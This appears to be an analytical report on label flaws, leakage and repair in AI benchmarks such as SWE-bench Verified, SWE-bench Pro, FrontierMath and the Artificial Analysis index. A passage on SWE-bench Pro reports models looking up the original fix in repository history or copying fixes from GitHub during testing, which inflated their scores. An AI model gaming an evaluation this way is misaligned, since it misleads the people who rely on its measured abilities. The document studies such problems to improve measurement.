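SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented example of a major developer rejecting a benchmark. Each task comes from a bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to change the code without seeing the tests used to grade the change. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while the rest already pass and should keep passing.

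OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to fix problems with the original SWE-bench. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* described the original tests as "often overly specific". Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly graded.

By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI, whose own models are scored on the benchmark, wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

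| Flaw | Tasks | Share of the 138 | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Tests check functions the task doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other flaws | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In a task from sympy, a mathematics library, the original code change fixed three bugs. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

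The 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model often failed, and tests that reject correct solutions are more common among such tasks. The audit establishes that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are flawed, but gives no rate for the 362 tasks it didn't cover. If 5% of those were flawed, the total would be 20%, and if 20% were, it would be 31%. Reviewing a random 100 of the 362 would have narrowed this range considerably. If reviewers had found no flaws in that sample, the total would probably be below 19%.

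The selection also made lenient tests hard to find. Such tests accept incomplete solutions, so the tasks that have them tend to be among those a model solves consistently, which OpenAI left out. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in solutions that had passed. One AI agent searched each solution for unmet requirements and wrote new tests for them. The researchers kept a test only if the project's own fix passed it, and a second agent threw out tests of anything the task hadn't asked for. On SWE-bench Verified, 61 of 805 passing solutions from GPT-5.6 (7.6%) failed at least one new test. Counting those as failures lowers the model's score from 80.5% to 74.4%. The 7.6% is a share of solutions, not tasks, so it can't be added to OpenAI's 16.4%, but it does indicate that the benchmark passes some incomplete solutions as well as failing some correct ones.

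#### The earlier estimate of 5% to 10%

In June 2025, Brand and Denain had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions on the leaderboard had solved, reviewed 40 of them, and judged 14 invalid. If the same share of all 85 were invalid, those tasks would make up about 6% of the benchmark. Extending the rate to tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved raised the estimate to 10%. They judged strictly to get an upper bound and thought a looser standard might give about 5%.

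OpenAI's minimum of 16.4% is well above that upper bound. Sampling error doesn't fully explain the difference, because with 14 invalid tasks out of 40, the 95% interval for the flaw rate among unsolved tasks runs from about 22% to 50%, still below OpenAI's 59.4%. Brand and Denain hadn't chosen easier tasks either, since all five leading submissions had failed theirs. More likely, OpenAI's six or more engineers per task found flaws that a smaller review had missed, or they applied a harsher standard. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still quotes the 5% to 10% estimate.

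The choice between these estimates matters when correcting scores for label flaws. Suppose a model scores 80%. Its corrected score is 86% if 7.5% of tasks reject every correct solution, and 96% if 16.4% do. On the logit scale that latent-scale indices use, those corrected scores are 1.9 and 3.1.

#### Recall tests on three developers' models

OpenAI also tested whether models had memorized the tasks. For each task, GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw information out of GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's description, tests and original fix, and GPT-5 could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much task-specific information the replies contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

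All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini's example is the most convincing because the published prompt contained only the task's ID, and Gemini replied with details of the description and the exact code change. Claude received a short description of a change to astropy, an astronomy library. It named the right file and function, and quoted a comment from the code word for word. The GPT-5.2 example is weaker because the prompt said that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, which almost specifies the fix. But GPT-5.2 also included a check for a missing password, as the original fix did.

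These examples show that each model had seen some of the material. They don't show which model benefited most, or by how much, because OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model could recall. The closest thing to a measurement is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django, the web framework involved, had added this parameter around version 4.1. If the model had solved all 31 tasks through such knowledge, leakage would have added 6.2 points to its score. OpenAI describes only one of these solutions in detail, so the true figure could be much lower.

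OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real software development. There is strong evidence that tests were flawed and that models had seen some of the tasks. The evidence that leakage drove recent gains is much weaker, because OpenAI didn't measure leakage's effect on scores, and the BenchChecker estimate of 1.2 points for the leading submission suggests the effect is small.

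### Audits of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's recall test had found fewer and milder cases there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. The public part of SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks from 11 projects, and each task includes a written list of requirements meant to prevent unfair tests.

The next day, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026) described an audit of 100 random tasks. The most common problem was lenient tests, some of which barely checked the requested feature. In one task, the tests required a bug that made an operator meaning "is not one of" behave like "is one of". A commenter who audited the whole set later reported that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow.

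In May 2026 the startup Datacurve released a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, along with an audit of SWE-bench Pro. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve chose 30 random tasks from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on every task. A language model then judged whether each solution was correct. On SWE-bench Pro, the tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. On DeepSWE, the rates were 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve's own summary gives slightly different figures for SWE-bench Pro, 8% and 25%.

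The attempts on each benchmark, about 900, come from only 30 tasks. One badly graded task can account for more than 3% of the verdicts, so the rates for the full benchmark are quite uncertain. Datacurve also had a commercial reason to make its own benchmark look better.

An audit by Yao and colleagues casts doubt on the figures for DeepSWE. They found unmet requirements in 43.5% of 2,848 solutions that had passed its tests, which is about 20% of all the attempts they considered. On SWE-bench Pro, they found them in 29.2% of 751 passing solutions. Part of the disagreement probably arises because Datacurve's judge assessed whether a solution solved the problem, while Yao and colleagues rejected a solution if it violated any single requirement, even in a rare case. Their results also depend on the procedure they used. Their full audit confirmed only 49% of the rejections made by a shortcut that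 reran each new test on other solutions to the same task.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* followed in July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. As with SWE-bench Verified, these are minimum figures, because nobody in this audit reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

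Models can pass broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right that only 482 tasks were sound, the leading model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lenient tests can explain some of these passes, but the engineers chose lenient tests as the main problem in only about 69 tasks. The model must have passed at least 36 tasks with other flaws, perhaps by guessing an unstated requirement or by having seen the answer. A builder therefore can't assume that 66% is the highest possible score on a benchmark with 34% broken tasks.

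The most detailed audit came from the benchmark's own maintainers. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) define a valid task as one in which every solution that follows the instructions passes and every other solution fails. They repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, together 66% of the benchmark. That figure isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 30%, because more than half of the repairs concerned the grading setup, for example scripts that ran tests from the whole project when only a few were relevant. Excluding these and a few miscellaneous edits leaves 212 tasks with faulty instructions or tests, or 29% of the benchmark, which is very close to OpenAI's estimate.

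Dan and colleagues also measured false alarms. Engineers checked 200 tasks that AI-assisted audits had flagged in the last round and rejected the flags on 45. In 26 of those 45, the audit had wrongly claimed that the instructions gave away the solution. To check their repairs, the researchers had a second engineer solve each rewritten task without seeing the original or the fix. They also compared model results before and after the repairs. Every system had failed 18 of 27 tasks with faulty instructions, and after the repairs all the frontier systems solved 15 of those 18. Clearer instructions can make a task easier, but such a large change suggests that the faulty instructions caused most of these failures.

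#### Answers that models looked up during the test

SWE-bench Pro had a further problem that a recall test would miss. Its test environment included the project's full history, which contained the original fix. VentureBeat reports that in Datacurve's audit, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 looked up the fix in more than 12% of their attempts. These lookups accounted for about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. Gemini models did it about 1% of the time, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark over such copying before OpenAI withdrew its support, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

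Internet access had a similar effect. Dan and colleagues report that one frontier model copied fixes from GitHub, which hosts the projects, on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The difference of 114 tasks amounts to 15.6 points on the benchmark, far more than the estimates of training leakage on SWE-bench Verified. Unlike training leakage, researchers can measure this inflation directly by running the same model with and without access to the answers.

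### What a usable threshold would state

None of these organisations has published a numerical limit for excluding a benchmark. Epoch AI warns that leaked questions can inflate scores, particularly on the mathematics benchmark MATH Level 5, but doesn't specify how much inflation is too much. OpenAI abandoned one benchmark in which at least 16% of tasks were flawed and another in which about 30% were, but didn't say what share it would have accepted.

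A threshold for the share of bad items should distinguish items that reject correct answers from items that accept wrong ones, because they push scores in opposite directions. It should also depend on the best models' scores, because flaws that are tolerable when a benchmark is new can disqualify it two years later, when scores are higher. If 16.4% of tasks reject correct solutions and the leading model scores 40%, those tasks could account for at most 27% of its failures. If the leading model scores 80%, they could account for up to 82%.

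The useful measure of leakage is how many points it adds to a model's score, not whether any model can recite a question. By late 2026 some model has probably seen part of almost every public benchmark, so excluding benchmarks after a single case of recall would leave very few. An exclusion rule also has to specify which models' scores matter. The Phi and Mistral results on GSM1k would be a good reason not to use GSM8K to compare small models, but not to remove it from an estimate of frontier growth, because the frontier models' scores showed almost no inflation.

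The more certainty the rule requires, the more items a builder has to review. If experts find 15 bad items in a random sample of 100, the 95% interval for the share of bad items in the whole benchmark runs from about 9% to 23%, so the sample is too small to show whether that share is above a limit of 10%. The rule should also state who decides that an item is bad, because OpenAI's engineers and its AI-assisted reviewers differed by 49 tasks after examining the same 286.

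A complete rule might exclude a benchmark from the growth calculation if more than 10% of its items are flawed, or if leakage adds more than 5 points to the score of any record-holding model, with 95% confidence in either case. These limits are only examples. This rule would exclude SWE-bench Verified, because its 82 flawed tasks exceed the limit of 50 even if the rest are sound. It would exclude the original version of SWE-bench Pro for the same reason. MMLU, with an estimated 6.49% of faulty questions, would meet the limit for label flaws but still need a leakage test.

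An audit that checks only suspicious items, as OpenAI's audits did, can justify excluding a benchmark if those items alone exceed the limit. To justify keeping a benchmark, a builder needs to audit a random sample, because checking only suspicious items can't show that the rest are sound.

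## Dropping, retiring, repairing or replacing a benchmark

When a benchmark fails an audit, the index's builder can delete all its scores, keep the old scores but stop adding new ones, fix the faulty items, or switch to a new version. For growth estimates, the main difference between these remedies is how they affect the scores of old models.

### What each remedy changes

Deleting a benchmark removes its scores for every model. Recalculating the index without them keeps old and new models comparable and takes very little effort. Deletion makes most sense when the scores were never reliable. It can also remove models from a latent-scale index. Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so a model with exactly four such scores drops out if one of them came from the deleted benchmark. If the oldest models drop out, the growth series gets shorter.

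Retiring a benchmark means keeping its existing scores but no longer testing new models on it. This suits a benchmark whose answers leaked at a known date, because the leak can't have affected earlier models. A latent-scale index can handle the missing scores. A weighted average needs a score from every model on every benchmark, so its builder has to remove the benchmark from the formula and can only continue the series separately.

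The work needed to repair a benchmark depends on what is wrong. To remove a bad item, the builder only needs the stored results for each item. To correct an answer key, the builder has to regrade the stored answers. If the question itself was faulty, models have to answer the corrected version, and some old models may no longer be available. The LessWrong post *Every benchmark is broken* recommends small repair releases, because models then need to be rerun only on the changed tasks. It said a "Terminal-Bench 2.1" of this kind would be welcome. A version with that name later appeared, with the same 89 tasks and fixes to their instructions and environments.

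Replacing a benchmark with new questions removes leaked items and leaves room for scores to rise, but old and new scores can't be compared unless enough models are tested on both versions. It is the most expensive remedy. In Epoch AI's podcast discussion *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, one speaker argues that benchmarks get more expensive to build as the tasks AI can do become more impressive. Running them can get more expensive too. The costliest model on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026 averaged $3.25 per task, and the costliest in October averaged $13.04, though both the models and the tasks were different.

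| Remedy | Comparing old and new models | Coverage of the skill | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all scores | Possible after recalculation | Lost unless another benchmark tests it | Very low |
| Retire | Possible on a latent scale, through other benchmarks | Kept for old models only | Very low |
| Remove bad items | Possible after recalculation | Mostly kept | Low after the audit |
| Correct bad items | Possible for models that are regraded or rerun | Kept | Moderate to high |
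| Replace | Possible through models tested on both versions | Kept, but the skill may change | Highest |

The coverage lost by deleting a benchmark depends on which benchmarks remain. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A second coding benchmark is therefore a modestly better substitute for a deleted coding benchmark than a mathematics benchmark is. If the models compared varied widely in ability, these figures overstate how interchangeable benchmarks are among the few leading models, where specialisation matters more.

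A replacement can also have the same problems as the original. An index builder would have had to break the coding series twice in half a year if they had switched to SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, as OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* advised, and dropped it in July, after OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*.

### Removing items from SWE-bench Verified

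Epoch AI leaves 16 of the 500 tasks out of its version of SWE-bench Verified because they don't run reliably on its systems. Some have tests that need network access, and others specify software versions that conflict with the project's code. Epoch AI scores models on the remaining 484 tasks, one of which has an amended list of tests.

Suppose a builder removes a share f of the items. A model solves a share s of the items that remain and a share q of the removed ones. Its score on the full benchmark was (1 − f)s + fq, and its new score is s, so

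change in score = f(s − q)

For Epoch AI, f is 16/500, or 3.2%. The largest possible change is 3.2 percentage points, for a model that solves all 484 remaining tasks and none of the 16. The real effect was much smaller for GPT-5 Mini, which scored 59.9% on the leaderboard with the 16 tasks and would have scored 59.8% without them. These figures imply that it solved about 10 of the 16, close to its success rate on the rest.

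Epoch AI also points out that 11 of the 16 tasks are known to be solvable, because each had been solved by at least one run on that leaderboard. A model that solved those 11 and every task outside the 16 would score 99% on the full benchmark and 100% on the reduced one.

The formula also applies to growth. If models do about as well on the removed items as on the others, removal changes neither their scores nor the trend. The trend changes only if the gap between s and q changes over time. The measured gain between two models could shift by at most 6.4 points, which would require the older model to solve only the removed tasks and the newer one to solve only the rest.

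Developers have also excluded different sets of tasks. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, so the exclusions could change their scores by up to 4.6 and 2.2 points respectively. Anthropic tested later models on all 500. A growth estimate based on developers' reports therefore mixes slightly different benchmarks, although the effect is probably well under a point if the excluded tasks are of ordinary difficulty.

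The effect can be much larger when the removed tasks are flawed, because s and q can then differ widely. Rescaling on the assumption that no model passes a flawed task turns a score of 80% into 96% if 16.4% of tasks are flawed. If the model solved 40% of the flawed tasks, its score without them is only 88%. Removing items is more accurate than rescaling when the builder has results for each task, because the builder can then calculate the right figure directly.

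How models take the test may matter more than which tasks it includes. In February 2026 Epoch AI changed the software that lets models work on the tasks and raised the limits on how much text they could process. Scores improved significantly, although the tasks stayed the same. Epoch AI reran key models, and its default graph now shows only results from the new setup. Epoch AI also deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix and blocks network access, so that models can't look up the answer. This addresses copying during the test without removing any tasks. On FrontierCode 2.0, Artificial Analysis instead gives an attempt a score of zero if an automatic scan flags it for looking up the solution.

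### Correcting FrontierMath

Epoch AI made a much larger repair to FrontierMath. By May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid but planned a full human review before publishing new scores. The corrected version came out on 12 June. The changes listed in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* cover 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%.

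| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems in the new version | 295 | 43 |

Epoch AI kept nearly all the faulty problems in Tiers 1–3 but removed 7 of the 19 in Tier 4. The hardest problems may also be the hardest to repair. Removing them could unintentionally make a benchmark easier, and part of the rise in scores would then come from the change in difficulty.

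FrontierMath scores rose after the repair while rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Epoch AI's posts as reproduced in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Epoch AI first reran only a selection of notable models, with Claude Fable 5 and the GPT Pro models to follow, so a trend through the corrected scores would initially have depended on which models it had chosen.

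The original version of FrontierMath is still available, and its scores have been part of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* includes, for example, a score of 8% for GPT-5 nano on the February 2025 version. Keeping both versions in a latent-scale fit would preserve the old scores and use models tested on both to link them. But the versions share 203 problems, so a model with both scores would have much of its FrontierMath performance counted twice. To avoid this, an index builder could use the corrected score wherever a model has one and the original score only for the others.

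### Artificial Analysis from version 4.0 to 5.0.1

Artificial Analysis has made the best-documented series of changes to a composite index. Its published version history lists seven sets of benchmark changes between January and November 2026.

| Version | Removed or replaced | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0, January | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench | Terminal-Bench Hard |
| 4.1, June | IFBench; Terminal-Bench Hard (by Terminal-Bench 2.1); τ²-Bench Telecom (by τ³-Banking) | |
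| 4.1.1, August | | τ³-Banking, Humanity's Last Exam, AA-LCR, AA-Omniscience |
| 4.2, September | GPQA Diamond | AA-LCR, SciCode |
| 4.3, September | τ³-Banking (by AutomationBench-AA); Terminal-Bench 2.1 (by Terminal-Bench 4.0) | |
| 5.0, October | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR; Humanity's Last Exam (by HLE-Diamond); CritPt (by the hard subset of CritPt v2) | AA-Omniscience |
| 5.0.1, November | | CritPt v2 |

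Of the ten benchmarks in version 4.0, Terminal-Bench, AA-Omniscience, Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt continue in new versions, and the other six are no longer in the index. Some benchmarks were included for only a few months. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, was added in August 2025 and removed five months later. τ³-Banking, which simulates customer support at a financial company, was included from June to September 2026.

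Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond, τ³-Banking and IFBench (which measures whether models follow precise instructions) from its index but still tests new models on them, so anyone can check how the leading models score. It also removed MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025, and has stopped actively reporting results for them.

#### The stated reasons

According to VentureBeat, Artificial Analysis made the January removals because leading models had become too good for the old tests to distinguish between them, and because it wanted the index to measure work that people are paid to do. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench "due to saturation" and described the new versions of Terminal-Bench and τ-Bench as more robust, more realistic and better at separating leading models. It removed GPQA Diamond in September, also because of saturation.

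The table below counts the stated reasons for 14 removals or replacements and nine repairs. The repairs cover questions, answer keys and grading, but not changes to Elo ratings and their judges or swaps of discontinued grading models. Some decisions had several reasons, so the columns add up to more than these totals.

| Stated reason | Removals and replacements (14) | Repairs (9) |
|---|---|---|
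| Saturation | 8 | 1 |
| Relevance to real work | 5 | 0 |
| Label flaws or faulty grading | 4 | 8 |
| Leakage | 0 | 1 |
| Broken external software | 0 | 1 |
| No reason given | 5 | 0 |

A few of these classifications are debatable. The count includes "more robust" as a reference to label flaws and the removal of published questions from AA-Omniscience as a precaution against leakage, although Artificial Analysis doesn't explain that removal. The five cases without a stated reason are the two replacements in version 4.3 and the removals of GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR in version 5.0. GDPval-AA had the largest weight in the index as recently as August.

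Since January, Artificial Analysis has not given leakage as the reason for removing any whole benchmark from this index. SWE-bench Pro, which it dropped because models were copying answers, was never part of the index. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is still included, even though its highest-scoring model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, could state many of the hidden test rules. Concern about leakage has had more effect on which benchmarks Artificial Analysis adds. It prefers private test sets, and Artificial Analysis (2026) notes that FrontierCode 2.0's tasks stay private "to avoid contamination".

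#### Repairs and their effects

Most repairs changed the index very little. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) began using a newer model to grade answers on Humanity's Last Exam, AA-LCR and AA-Omniscience, and adopted corrected tasks and grading for τ³-Banking. Most models moved by less than one index point, and the order at the top stayed the same. The largest change, a rise of 2.7 points for Muse Spark 1.2, is big enough to matter if such a model is near the start or end of a growth line.

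Artificial Analysis corrected 16 answer keys in AA-LCR, a 100-question benchmark that tests reasoning across long documents. A model that had answered all 16 correctly without getting credit would gain 16 points on AA-LCR but only 0.8 points on the index, because the benchmark's weight was 5%. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, Artificial Analysis raised the time limit for running a solution from 60 to 300 seconds so that slow but correct code could pass. It removed both benchmarks less than eight weeks later. The repairs had little effect on the index in that time, but they made the record of the tested models more accurate.

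Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, more thoroughly, cutting it from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It removed the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, rewrote ambiguous or erroneous ones, and added new ones. Models' net scores, which subtract points for wrong answers, fell by an average of 2 points. The median drop was only 0.6, so a few models must have fallen much further. Because Artificial Analysis made all these revisions together, the drop doesn't measure how much the published questions had inflated scores.

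Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail that includes leakage checks, the hidden requirements in its tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset. For AA-Omniscience, a second score on only the old questions that were kept unchanged would separate the effect of removing bad items from the effect of adding new ones.

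#### When the choice of items depends on the models

The new version of CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, is both repaired and deliberately harder. The CritPt team corrected errors, typos and underspecified statements in the 70 problems. Artificial Analysis then removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts, and the index uses the remaining 40.

Removing the easy problems magnifies differences between strong models. If a model solves all 30 easy problems and a share h of the hard ones, its score on the full set is (30 + 40h)/70. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the hard subset and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both solved every easy problem, their full scores would be 84% and 78%. The gap is 11 points on the subset and about 6 on the full set. Any later improvement on the hard problems will also appear 1.75 times (70/40) as large on the subset, so a weighted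 average with unchanged weights will appear to grow faster than it would with the full set.

Humanity's Last Exam is biased in the same direction for a different reason. Its questions were chosen partly because six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got them wrong. The benchmark may therefore understate what those six models could do, so Artificial Analysis discourages comparing their scores directly with those of models that weren't used in the selection. A growth line from one of the six to a newer model would be too steep. HLE-Diamond may have inherited some of this bias, since it was built by cleaning and refining the original questions.

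HLE-Diamond also tests something slightly different because 272 of its 1,000 questions include an image. Artificial Analysis previously used 2,158 text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Models that can't process images receive only the text but are still graded on all 1,000 questions. If such a model failed every image question, it would lose up to 27 points on HLE-Diamond and 2.7 on the index.

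#### Scores across versions

Artificial Analysis recalculates published scores when it changes the index, so headline figures are comparable only within the same version. The top score fell from 73 to about 50 when version 4.0 came out in January. It was 60 in June and 63 in August, then 58 in October after the switch to version 5.0. Someone who plotted these figures as one series would wrongly conclude that the best AI models had got worse twice in a year.

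The switch to version 5.0 also widened the gap between the leading model and the best open-weights model (one whose developer publishes its parameters or plans to), from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12. The new tests were harder, and more of them were private. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weights models tune more aggressively towards benchmarks, which would make the gap look too small on public tests. The larger share of private tests might therefore explain part of the change, but the gap was widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, whose questions are public, so difficulty probably explains more of it.

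Along with version 5.0, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index, which tracks capability over time on one continuous scale. The Progress Index is the appropriate one for measuring growth, so the main index can change its benchmarks to stay useful for comparing current models.

### Epoch AI's criteria and the "Flawed" label

Epoch AI removes benchmarks much less readily. It says it looks for benchmarks that are "diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated, and widely used". Scores must lie between 0 and 1, which rules out Elo ratings such as those of WebDev Arena. For benchmarks run by other organisations, it also gives priority to rigorous evaluation and to tests it couldn't afford to run itself. None of these criteria limits label flaws or leakage.

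Epoch AI prefers unsaturated benchmarks but doesn't remove old ones. It added older benchmarks, with scores from developers' reports, because a wider range of difficulty makes the capability estimates more precise. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls the index "saturation-proof" for this reason. A benchmark that every current model has mastered can still help compare models from 2023. In the Artificial Analysis index, the same benchmark would take up weight without distinguishing between current models, so both builders have good reasons for their opposite policies.

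It is less clear whether the policy also suits a flawed benchmark. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" in its collection of benchmark results, but kept maintaining its own version of the test into March 2026. The label warns readers, but Epoch AI's published method for the index has no rule that removes a labelled benchmark or reduces its weight. The method adjusts for noise in each benchmark, but it estimates that noise from the scores and doesn't use audits.

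Known errors don't disqualify a benchmark. Epoch AI's list of included benchmarks still has the original version of FrontierMath, with rescaled scores. Ho and colleagues included SWE-bench Verified in the data for their 2025 version of the index. It probably still counts, since no published rule would have removed it, but Epoch AI doesn't name the individual benchmarks in its description of the current fit.

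If the benchmark does count, it has the most influence on the software engineering version of the index. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, this version uses only the coding benchmarks from the general index, and a model can qualify with scores on just two, so an error in one of them could account for much of the model's result. Epoch AI warns against using the domain versions to measure long-term growth, because it scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

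In the general index, new benchmarks can dilute the influence of a flawed one. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives a total of 41 benchmarks, and the company reported in the July 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief* that seven recent additions to its collection were also used in the index. But this helps only models tested on the new benchmarks. The index score of a 2024 model with results on five benchmarks still depends on those five unless someone tests it on the new ones, so the additions do little to correct the early part of the growth line.

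In July, Epoch AI advertised for a researcher to critique and review benchmarks, and in October it announced a benchmark auditing initiative in *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026). The audits could supply the error rates that the index needs for rescaling, as the FrontierMath review did, but Epoch AI would still have to decide at what error rate rescaling is no longer enough.

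## Giving a suspect benchmark less weight

An index builder can also keep a suspect benchmark but reduce its influence. In a weighted average, the builder changes the weights by hand. In a latent-scale index, the statistical fit determines each benchmark's influence, so it can rise or fall without anyone deciding to change it.

### More weight for private tests

Artificial Analysis has given more weight to private test sets, whose owners don't publish the questions or the answers. These sets made up 20% of its index in version 4.1. In September 2026 it doubled their share to 40% "to prevent gaming", reasoning that developers find it harder to tune their models to a test they can't see. The share rose to 45% later that month and to 60% in October.

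| Private benchmark | Version 4.2 | Version 4.3 | Version 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| CritPt | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AutomationBench-AA | – | 5% | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | – | – | 15% |
| Total | 40% | 45% | 60% |

Most of this change came from swapping benchmarks. AutomationBench-AA, for example, took over τ³-Banking's 5% weight. But one public benchmark, GDPval-AA, lost weight before it left the index. It counted for 20% in June and, according to Artificial Analysis, for 10% in version 4.3. The cut may simply have made room for AA-Briefcase, which also tests professional work.

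The larger private share limits how much leakage can inflate the index. If leakage added 10 points to every public benchmark, it would raise a model's index score by 8 points in version 4.1 and by 4 points in version 5.0. If that inflation built up over two years, it would add 4 points a year to measured growth in version 4.1 and 2 points a year in version 5.0.

#### What privacy leaves exposed

Some private tests reveal more than others. Until version 5.0, CritPt's problems were public and only its solutions were private, so a developer could have paid physicists to solve the problems and then trained a model on their answers. Artificial Analysis also publishes sample questions for some of its private tests, which developers can use to tune a model towards the same style. But it calibrated the public part of AA-Omniscience so that models perform about equally well on the public and private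 questions. If a later model does much better on the public ones, it was probably trained on them.

Testing also exposes a benchmark's questions, because Artificial Analysis has to send them to the developer's servers when a model runs only there. It runs each of the 132 FrontierCode tasks three times, so testing one model at five effort settings means 1,980 attempts. For AA-Briefcase, it also sends out the marking criteria. The judges are models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and a given criterion always goes to the same judge, so each company's systems receive about a third of the criteria. This exposure becomes leakage only if a company keeps the material and trains on it, which outsiders can't easily check. CritPt avoids part of the problem because a separate grading server holds its answers.

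A developer can inflate its score on a private test without seeing any questions. Suppose it submits five equally good versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score. If random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 2 points, that version's score will be about 2.3 points too high on average.

Keeping a benchmark's problems private doesn't correct wrong answer keys, and it makes them harder for outsiders to find. FrontierMath's problems were mostly private, and Epoch AI still had to correct or remove 42% of them.

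Readers also have to trust whoever owns the questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026), the benchmark's private tasks come from a partnership with Zapier, which sells software for automating office work. FrontierCode belongs to Cognition, which sells AI coding tools. Together the two benchmarks make up 20% of the index. Such companies know which tasks matter to customers, but they may also favour tasks that suit their own products. Latent-scale indices have commercial ties as well. Google DeepMind paid for the study by Ho and colleagues, which ranks Google's models. The study's code is public, though, so outsiders can rerun the analysis, which they can't do with a private test.

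### Weights that come from a statistical fit

The private share refers to the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis uses item response theory for its Progress Index, which is meant for comparisons over time. The Epoch Capabilities Index is the better-documented example of how such a method weights benchmarks.

In Epoch AI's Bayesian fit, each benchmark b has its own noise level σ_b. This is the standard deviation of models' scores around the expected score when the expected score is 50%. For any expected score μ, given by the logistic equation, the standard deviation is

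2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ))

so scores scatter less near 0% and 100%. How much a score reveals about a model's capability depends on this scatter and on how steeply the expected score rises with capability. Statisticians measure it as information, which is approximately the square of the steepness divided by the variance of the score. The logistic curve has steepness α_bμ(1 − μ), where α_b is the benchmark's slope. Therefore

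information ≈ [α_bμ(1 − μ)]² / [4σ_b²μ(1 − μ)] = α_b²μ(1 − μ) / (4σ_b²)

If the benchmarks' difficulties, slopes and noise levels are known and their errors are independent, a model's capability estimate is roughly a weighted average of the capabilities that its individual scores imply. Each score's weight is its share of the total information from all the model's scores.

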